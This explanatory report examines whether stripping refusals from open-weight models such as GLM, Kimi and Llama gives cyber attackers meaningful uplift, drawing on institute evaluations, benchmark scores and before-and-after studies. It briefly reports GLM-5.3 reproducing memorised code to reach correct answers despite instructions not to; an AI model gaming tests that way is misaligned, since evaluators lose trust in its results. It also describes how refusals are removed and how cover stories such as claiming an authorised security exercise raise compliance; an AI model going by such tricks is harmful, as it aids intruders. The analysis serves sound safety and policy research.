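# Does removing refusals from open AI models give cyber attackers real help?

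## What does removing refusals change, and what counts as uplift?

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, is an AI model whose parameters (the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training) anyone can download, run privately and modify. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its provider's computers, and people can use it only through the provider's service. Developers of both kinds usually train their models to refuse requests that the developers consider harmful. Hobbyists and companies have learned to remove these refusals from open-weight models, and they have published thousands of the modified versions. People disagree about how much this helps someone who wants to break into computers or write malicious software, partly because most security knowledge is dual-use, so an explanation of a software flaw can help an administrator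 fix it or an intruder exploit it.

### Refusals inside the model, safeguards around it

A language model first learns from a large body of text, and much of what it can do in computer security comes from there. The developer then trains it further, using people's judgments of its answers to steer it towards the ones they prefer. For a request that the developer classes as harmful, the preferred answer is a refusal. The American broadcaster NPR reported that this method lets some harmful requests through and refuses some innocent ones (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WXXI News, May 2026). For the most part, this later training changes which questions a model answers and leaves in place what it learned earlier.

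OpenAI kept dangerous material out of the training text for its open-weight GPT-OSS models, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a May 2026 Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times. Removing refusals from such a model should restore less dangerous knowledge, because the model learned less of it in training. But the approach suits cyber security poorly, because text that teaches an attack usually teaches the defence as well.

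A hosted model has a second set of safeguards outside the model itself. The provider can filter requests and answers, log use, ban accounts and require proof of identity for access to sensitive functions. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that misused Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026). The provider can do none of this when a model runs on the user's own machine. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

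Refusals are easy to remove. The Financial Times removed them from one of Meta's Llama models in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Sokhansanj (2025) reviewed earlier research in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* and concluded that removing refusals does not substantially reduce a model's performance on general tasks. An intact model is an open-weight model as its developer released it, including its refusals, and a stripped model is one that someone has altered so that it rarely or never refuses.

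### Private running is a separate change

Warnings about stripped models often confuse the effects of removing refusals with the effects of running a model privately. When a model runs privately, no provider filters the requests, logs them or closes the account, whether the model is stripped or intact. Someone who asks an intact model on a laptop to explain a known software flaw may well get an answer, and no company will see the question.

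Removing refusals changes what the model answers, wherever it runs. A September 2026 SC Media report describes a company that sells access, through a web browser, to models with their refusals removed. Their uses include offensive cyber operations and security testing. Customers send their requests to an operator that could in principle record them. The company lets customers set up their own moderation and had not yet put robust identity checks in place. Such services were rare a year earlier. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 in a large marketplace for hosted models.

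An attacker who values secrecy gains it from the open release of the weights. Removing refusals adds only the answers the model would otherwise have refused to give, so it should not be blamed for the secrecy.

### How many stripped models there are

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026) reports that in late September, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face whose owners advertised them as uncensored or without safeguards. Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models. A search there for one popular label returned more than 8,000 models at the start of October, according to CBS News. In May, NPR put the number under that label at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

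A repository is only a folder of files, though, and most of these folders hold copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, of which 3,471 held original stripped models and 8,164 held compressed or repackaged versions of them. The rest held merged models and datasets. An AI model sorted the repositories in one pass and no person checked the result, so these figures are approximate too. 10a Labs also discarded 30 percent of its keyword search results as false positives. If Tech Against Terrorism relied on similar searches, 29,000 is probably too high as a count of stripped models and much too high as a count of different ones. The growth is harder to doubt, since new originals rose from about 89 a month before an automated removal tool appeared in late 2025 to about 338 a month afterward.

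The fullest tally of downloads is Sokhansanj's, which found 43.1 million across 8,608 repositories up to 9 September 2025, with no figures available for 837 of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular small Alibaba model with its refusals intact, had 38.4 million by itself. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because Hugging Face publishes no figures per user and someone who starts a model on a fresh cloud machine downloads it again each time. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models built for fiction whose makers had not set out to remove refusals.

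Other totals differ because they cover different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. But the most downloaded entry, with 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original release by the French company Mistral, so the paper's definition evidently includes models whose refusals nobody had removed. The developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times in May 2026 that users had made more than 3,500 models with it and that people had downloaded these 13 million times. The developer has an interest in these figures, and nobody else seems to have confirmed them.

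These numbers all measure supply, and few of them concern hacking. Of the 1,643 public software projects that 10a Labs found built around stripped models, 37 percent were general chatbots and 16 percent were cybersecurity tools.

### Usable ability and uplift

A model helps an attacker with a task only if it answers and the answer works. Its usable ability at that task is therefore roughly a product:

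usable ability ≈ compliance rate × skill

The compliance rate is the share of requests of a given kind that the model answers instead of refusing. Skill is the chance of success once the model makes the attempt. Stripping raises compliance and, if it does no damage, leaves skill where it was. The resulting difference in usable ability between the intact and the stripped version of one model is the safety gap, which the Safety Gap study set out to measure. Whether an attacker is better off depends on a different comparison:

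uplift = success with the stripped model − success with the best alternative

The alternative might be a hosted model, a search engine, a ready-made tool, a hired specialist or the attacker's own knowledge. The attacker can also always use the intact version of the same model, so uplift can't exceed the safety gap, though it can be much smaller.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a skill of 0.6 at some task. If the intact version already complies 95 percent of the time, stripping it to full compliance raises usable ability from 0.57 to 0.60, a safety gap of 0.03. If the intact version complies only 5 percent of the time and the stripped one 95 percent, usable ability rises from 0.03 to 0.57, a safety gap of 0.54. The second gap is eighteen times as large, though the model is equally skilled in both cases. But if the attacker's best alternative already succeeds half the time,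 the uplift in the second case is only 0.57 minus 0.50, or 0.07, because the attacker could have got most of the help elsewhere.

The uplift depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a hosted model whose provider catches and bans half of the attackers before they finish, its success rate falls to 0.25 and the uplift rises to 0.32, although the open-weight model has not changed. Running the model privately matters here, but it would not be enough without stripping, because the intact model succeeds only 3% of the time on the attacker's own machine. The uplift also depends on how much stripping damages the model. If stripping lowers the model's skill from 0.6 to 0.53, the original uplift of 0.07 almost disappears.

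The formula simplifies in at least two ways. First, it treats compliance as a fixed property of a model, when it depends on how people ask. *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026), from the Czech broadcaster ČT24, reports that Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make to 162 models. Standard models answered 1.9 percent when the user openly declared a terrorist purpose and 16.9 percent when the user claimed to be doing security research. Thirteen models with their refusals removed answered between 87 and 92 percent. These are terrorism requests, so the rates do not carry over to hacking, but they show that an attacker without a stripped model can get more help from a standard one by using a cover story than by admitting the real purpose.

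The formula also treats a task as one request, but an intrusion takes many steps, and the model may refuse at any of them. With ten requests and an independent 5 percent chance of refusal at each, an attacker avoids refusal altogether only about 60 percent of the time. The gain of 0.03 in the first case therefore understates the effect of removing refusals on long tasks, at least for an attacker who gives up at the first refusal, though most would reword the request and try again.

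Published figures on stripped models mostly measure the first factor, whether the model answers. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts, on subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instruction, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent, counting partial answers as compliance and garbled ones as refusals. CBS News reported that one Llama model's score on a Tech Against Terrorism benchmark fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 after stripping. That benchmark records only whether the model supplies the requested material. These results show that stripping gets models to answer, but not whether the answers are useful or what else the person asking could have used.

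### What each side is betting on

People who think removing refusals adds little argue mainly that nearly every attacker is about as likely to succeed with the best alternative as with a stripped model. Attack techniques are public because defenders need to know them, and hosted models will explain many of them to anyone who asks as a student or an administrator. Skilled attackers already have tools and experience, and may have access to a hosted model stronger than any they could download. Unskilled attackers can get answers from a stripped model but may not be able to use them. The developer of the removal tool made a similar argument to NPR, comparing AI to a search engine, which criminals also use. On this view, the intact model also complies with nearly all requests for much ordinary security work, so removing refusals can't increase compliance much there.

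The opposing view is that removing refusals helps attackers by sharply raising compliance on a limited set of tasks. Refusals may look unimportant when averaged over all security questions, but an attacker needs working malicious code, or help with evasion (keeping an attack from being noticed by security software or staff) or targeting (choosing and researching victims and tailoring an attack to them). If hosted and intact models decline those requests and a stripped model (one with its refusals removed) does not, compliance rises from near zero to near 100% on the tasks where help is hardest to get elsewhere. The stripped models that the Financial Times tested with the AI safety company Alice responded to prompts involving malware. Bans and monitoring make hosted models an even worse alternative for anyone who has to use them repeatedly. People with little skill of their own would gain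 most, because they have the least to fall back on.

The terrorism figures support the second side on openly harmful requests, where the jump in compliance is large and a cover story closes only a small part of the gap. They don't show how many requests in a real intrusion look openly harmful, or how good the alternatives are for those that do. Both sides also need a value for skill, though neither has to defend one to state its case. If skill is 0.1 instead of 0.6, the same rise in compliance from 0.05 to 0.95 adds only 0.09, which is the most the uplift could be even for an attacker with no alternatives.

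## How capable are open models at cyber attacks, and how often do they refuse?

Removing refusals adds no skill, so it can only give attackers access to skill the model already has. Someone who holds the weights can also train the model further on hacking, which may make it more capable, but that is a separate step and takes more work. How much removing refusals could matter therefore depends on how good the best open-weight models are at attacks and how often they refuse to help before the change. Government institutes in Britain and the United States measured both during 2026.

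### What the strongest open models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skill of leading AI models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is its first public comparison of open-weight and hosted models. It covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which AISI chose because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

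AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone technical with little security background, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

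AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest hosted models for hacking.

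AISI gives the range less weight than the short tasks, partly because it has few ranges. It is also hard to tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Based on both tests, AISI estimated that the two open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best hosted ones. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

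Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. TechInformed later reported that Moonshot had released them. The main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flaw and tries to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The score rises as the exploit gets closer to full control of the program.

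Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The difference was starker for the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models achieved it for 20 on average. These scores vary a little between rounds of testing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent two weeks earlier, but that three-point difference is small beside a gap of more than forty points.

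On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six and seven for the most reliable hosted models. With only ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1 percent to more than 40 percent. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in.

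Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August, after holding back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls because it had found the model so good at exploiting flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 and concluded that open weights had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected security defenders in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes both models as strong at building complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). On 100 tasks from a harder Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 gained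 full control of the target program 4 percent of the time, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, so it has reasons to present the model as dangerous, but its findings agree with those of public bodies. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). However, Mythos Preview is a less demanding comparison than it was in April. CAISI gave it 57.2 on ExploitBench in early July, 19 points below the average of the leading US models in the Kimi K3 comparison.

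Longer attacks remain harder for open-weight models than single exploits. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

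### What an attack costs to run

Open-weight models are much cheaper to run than hosted models of similar skill. AISI compared them at the prices that each developer advertises for its own service, with these results:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full run on the cyber range (100 million tokens) | about $85 | about $46 | about $85 | $1.19 |
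| One short task that both models in the pair always solved | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. Someone who runs a model on their own machines pays for hardware and electricity instead.

At these prices, a single run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 71 runs with V4-Pro. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that finished the range once, costs far more than other open models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Extra runs are useless if a model can never get past a certain step, but they help a great deal if it succeeds occasionally. A model that completes an attack one time in ten has about an 88 percent chance of completing it at least once in 20 independent runs. Failed runs have no consequences in a simulation without defenders,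 but on a real network they could alert someone.

*DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a second-hand account on the Russian technology site the-geek.ru, reports a similar price difference in a more recent test. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested an open-weight DeepSeek model on two simulated company networks. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. DeepSeek completed 73 percent of the tasks on average, against 81 percent for Daybreak, an OpenAI cyber model that only trusted partners can use. These results put DeepSeek much closer to the best hosted models than the institutes' tests do. The models in Vals' test were following multi-step instructions, which may have spared them some of the planning where open-weight models get stuck.

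The price of tokens may matter less than the human time a model saves. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researcher was a specialist who knew what to give the model, so the experiment shows how much time an expert can save but doesn't show what a beginner could do.

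### Do the tests understate open models?

The evaluations may make open-weight models look weaker than they are. A model that writes at length before each step uses up a fixed token allowance sooner than a terse one, and may still be making progress when it reaches the limit. Evaluators also tend to run every model in much the same way, while a determined user would adapt the setup to one model and could train it further for the task. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and says its results probably underestimate them slightly.

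To check the effect of the token limit on the short tasks, AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens for each, twenty times the original allowance per attempt. The open-weight models still matched the same hosted models. AISI reports no such check for the range. GLM-5.2 stopped making progress at step 11, which suggests that something other than the token limit held it back, but Kimi K3's average of 17 steps could well rise with a larger token budget.

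Some private testers have rated open-weight models higher. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models on benchmarks of investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI measured how well models exploit known flaws. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, far below Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1 and GPT-5.5 at 40.7. Both results can be right if open-weight models have caught up more at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

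Other errors make open-weight models look more capable than they are. In tests separate from its attack scenarios, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory, even after testers had told it not to (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). ExploitBench may also reward memory, because it is built from public flaws. A model that remembers an exploit for a known flaw does help an attacker, but its memory is no help with unpublished flaws.

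The institutes also switched off the external safeguards on the US models to measure the most these models can do. Ordinary customers get the models with the safeguards on. The lag of 4 to 7 months therefore compares the models' capabilities, and an attacker would probably find a smaller difference between an open-weight model and an ordinary account with a hosted one.

### How often intact models refuse

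Unmodified open-weight models hardly ever refused in these tests. AISI found that V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, mostly in reverse engineering, but that repeating the request a few times got past these refusals. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the range. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular set it.

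CAISI measured refusals most directly. It ran GLM-5.2 on ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 messages for each, and recorded how far the model got before it refused. GLM-5.2 never refused. This is a demanding test, because a model with a 1 percent chance of refusing at each message would get through 300 messages only about 5 percent of the time.

The safety gap on these tasks is therefore close to zero. This is the best evidence so far for the view that removing refusals adds little. It covers finding flaws, writing exploits and moving through a network, which are central parts of an attack.

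But the tasks in these tests state no malicious purpose. They look like the exercises that security students and professional testers do, and a model that refused them would be of little use to defenders. So CAISI also wrote 30 requests with a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, covering attack planning, exploit development, sabotage and getting past common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI reworded them using the most effective of 30 published tricks for getting round refusals. Those tricks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

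GLM-5.2 never refused to develop exploits in one test but refused most malicious requests, including some for exploits, in the other. CAISI attributes the difference to safeguards that respond to openly malicious wording and do little without it. But the tests also differed in format, and CAISI did not vary wording and format separately. One test used single questions, while the other used long jobs in which the model worked with tools. A model may be less likely to refuse in the middle of a long technical job, whatever the job's purpose.

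Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 come closer to isolating the effect of a request's wording. The model refused a malicious request made directly, but complied 64 percent of the time when the researchers presented it as part of an authorised security exercise. Another simple manipulation raised this to 92 percent. Kumari reports that a version stripped of its refusals complied every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, stripping cut the refusal rate from above 90 percent to about 3 percent on one and 2 percent on the other. According to Fasano and colleagues, none of the techniques worked on Anthropic's hosted models with their safeguards on, though the company was testing its own product there.

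How much removing refusals helps depends on what the attacker would otherwise do. For someone who openly states a criminal purpose, it raises GLM-5.3's compliance from about zero to 100 percent. For someone who claims to be doing authorised testing, compliance rises from 64 to 100 percent. That person can also ask the unmodified model again, and if each attempt were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 95 percent of the time. Removing refusals then saves some effort but gives almost no help that was out of reach before. Attackers who don't know how to word a request, or don't want to bother, gain the most.

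An attacker can only leave out the purpose when the task itself doesn't reveal it. A request for a browser exploit can look the same whoever makes it, but a request to sabotage a particular hospital's systems reveals its purpose, and rewording it to hide that purpose may also remove the details needed for a useful answer. The cyber ranges can't show how models handle many such requests. The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model can finish it without trying to evade detection. The low refusal rates therefore apply to the technical core of an intrusion, but not to requests for help with hiding it or choosing victims.

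The institutes also tested only unmodified models. CAISI says its results are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2, because they cover misuse through prompts alone.

### What the lag means for abilities that hosted models restrict

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it before attackers had anything similar. Defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. AISI likewise describes the lag between hosted and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Once an open-weight model catches up, the restriction no longer keeps the ability from attackers, and the only remaining barrier is whatever refusals the open-weight model has. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview's count of complete exploits about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

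CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US models across its cyber benchmarks. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind hosted models on an index of cyber ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On its index of general ability, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, so by its measures they are further behind in hacking than in general ability.

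The disagreement over the lag matters because in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so a four-month lag would mean that open-weight models have matched those jumps, while a lag of six or seven months would put them at the level of January or February, before the jumps happened.

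AISI warned in July that its figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. The models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had caught up with all came out before April. A lag measured in months is also a poor guide when progress is uneven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best hosted model scores 10 in March and 20 in April. An open-weight model that reaches 10 in July looks four months behind. If it then gains one point a month, it will reach 20 the following May, thirteen months after the hosted model. It could also get there much sooner if its developer makes a jump of its own.

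Training methods may also limit open-weight models' hacking skill. A US government adviser alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the answers of Anthropic's hosted models, and The Decoder suggested that this was why K3 did badly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so those answers would contain little about exploits. If open-weight developers keep up by training on such answers, restrictions on hosted models also slow open-weight models' progress in hacking, and their lag in cyber should widen. The allegation is unproven, and GLM-5.3's results a month later suggest that a developer can overcome this obstacle, if it exists.

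On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two hosted OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, in every run they completed. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route through it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best on The Last Ones in AISI's July comparison, failed every time. Open-weight models that fell well short of the leading hosted models on The Last Ones would probably fail Zero Energy too, for now.

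The test conditions limit what this result shows. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the range had automatic protection on its machines but nobody responding to alerts, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI still regards the findings as a conservative estimate of what the two models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

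If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds for this jump, which nobody can predict, an open-weight model with the same ability would appear by mid-2027. Removing refusals would then give attackers more help, but only with tasks that the intact model refused. If its safeguards were like those of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, attackers could use most of its ability to break into networks without removing refusals.

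## Do models do better on cyber tests once refusals are gone?

The British and American institutes tested unmodified models, so their results show how much hacking skill open-weight models have but not what removing refusals would add. Measuring that requires giving the same model the same test before and after the change. Researchers have done this several times since mid-2025, on models with 360 million to 405 billion parameters. In November 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open-weight models, published its own comparison after an intruder replaced one of its models with a copy whose refusals had been removed.

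Removing refusals from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of cyber requests it helped with by half a percentage point on one set of requests and by 97 points on another. The gap came from differences in the requests and in how readily the original model answered them, not from any difference in the model's skill.

### Tests that the intact model does not refuse

OpenAI ran the most thorough experiment on the larger of its GPT-OSS models, before it released the weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous the model could become in the hands of an attacker who knows how to train AI models and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch.

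The team therefore did much more than remove refusals. It made one version that refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. It trained another version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. It then tested the versions on professional-level challenges held out of training and on five cyber ranges, four of which it rated easy and one medium.

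Removing refusals couldn't improve the scores, because the original model never refused in the cyber tests. The extra training slightly raised the score on professional challenges, but the gain fell within the confidence intervals, so it could be due to chance. Every version scored below o3, which was then one of OpenAI's most capable hosted models. On the cyber ranges, all the models, including o3, scored 0 percent unless the testers gave them hints.

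Most of the failures came from wasting time on slow commands, making mistakes with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. The model had a web browser but didn't try to use it in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing helped in only 4 percent. The team also tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, but none added more than four percentage points.

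An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional ones at least once. Someone searching public source code for flaws on their own machine could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably expose the attacker.

The same team got a very different result in biology. On a set of free-response questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the team removed its refusals and trained it further, it beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20 percent. Wallace and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the loss of refusals and to better use of the browser. So removing refusals helped this model a great deal, but only on tests it had been refusing.

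The experiment probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve, because the training challenges were few and included no real, previously unknown flaws, and the model had fairly basic tools. Some confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI also wanted to release the model and used the results in deciding to do so. None of this affects the finding that the intact model never refused, and other testers have since come close to reproducing that result. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark that splits an attack into stages, recorded 6 refusals in 648 runs of the two stages in which a model writes or revises an exploit. Two came from the same GPT-OSS model. The testers saw no refusals when models gathered weaknesses, filtered them or decided how to attack, and they concluded that models failed because their answers were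 wrong.

The 2025 scores are out of date. In 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each completed at least one simulated attack from start to finish. OpenAI's 2025 experiment used different ranges, but an open-weight model that completes any multi-step attack without hints is well ahead of anything in that experiment. Refusals have changed much less. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 also rarely or never refused tests of this kind. Intact open-weight models have therefore become much more useful for technical attack work, while the safety gap on that work has stayed close to zero.

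Developers still rely heavily on these tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, tests a new model on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular and finds that it performs about as well as comparable open-weight models. The report warns that such challenges are only a proxy, because they run in isolation and don't test whether a model can keep its access to a system or attack well-defended targets. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a coding model and leaves tests of a maliciously retrained version to later reports. OpenAI's results suggest that testing only the intact model misses little when puzzles are neutrally worded, though such testing could miss a great deal when requests sound harmful.

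### A model can refuse most harmful requests and still help with attacks

In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) measured how often six small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, refused a public set of a little over 300 generally harmful requests. He works for Leidos, an American defence and technology contractor, which paid for the research. He then gave the same models 1,000 cyber attack requests from a benchmark that Meta had built around ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The requests fall evenly into ten categories, which include scouting a target, evading defences, moving through a network and stealing data. Each model answered all 1,000 requests three times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer would help someone carry out the attack.

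Halloran removed refusals in two ways. One lowered the models' performance on general tasks by an average of 2.2 percent, and the other lowered it by 13.4 percent. The table shows results for the first method.

| Model | General refusal rate, intact → stripped | Cyber requests helped with, intact → stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% → 9.9% | 98.1% → 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% → 38.7% | 67.7% → 98.0% |
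| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% → 22.4% | 93.0% → 96.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 81.2% → 70.6% | 80.5% → 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 45.4% → 26.2% | 92.7% → 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning version | 39.3% → 26.5% | 59.0% → 82.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all the generally harmful requests, and removing its refusals lowered that rate by almost 90 percentage points. But the intact model already helped with 98.1 percent of the attack requests, so removing refusals could add at most 1.9 points, and it added half a point. Llama's refusals evidently did not cover this kind of cyber request.

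Qwen3-4B refused general requests about as often as Llama did, but its intact version helped with only about two thirds of the attack requests. Removing refusals raised that share by 30 points, out of a possible 32. The two models with large gains in the table were the ones that had helped least beforehand. The other four gained between 0.5 and 3.3 points.

Halloran doesn't report how often the intact models refused the cyber requests, so we can only infer that refusals held Qwen3-4B back. But his two ways of removing refusals took it to almost the same level, 98.0 and 97.8 percent, although one did far more damage to its other abilities. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B also reached almost the same level both ways, 82.4 and 82.3 percent. That is what one would expect if refusals were the obstacle, with the remaining 18 percent or so for Qwen2.5-14B being requests it couldn't answer usefully.

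The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B is an example of a model becoming more willing to answer but less skilled. The less damaging change barely affected its refusals or its cyber help. The more damaging change cut its general refusal rate from 81.2 to 34.8 percent, but the share of attack requests it helped with also fell, from 80.5 to 60.1 percent. Judged by refusals alone, the second version would have seemed more dangerous.

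Halloran also trained the stripped models on ordinary harmless instructions to see whether their refusals would return. Refusals returned at least partly in all six models, but cyber help fell in only three and rose in the other three. This is further evidence that a model's general refusal rate is a poor guide to how much it helps with attacks.

The experiment's weak point is that GPT-4o judged the answers by reading them and nobody ran them, so an answer that sounds right but contains broken code could count as help. A 4-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to be able to carry out 98 percent of the techniques in a catalogue of real attacks, given that far larger models stall halfway through a simulated one. The cyber scores therefore measure plausibility more than correctness, and they probably overstate skill in every row. The comparison between intact and stripped versions is less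 affected, because the same judge rated both.

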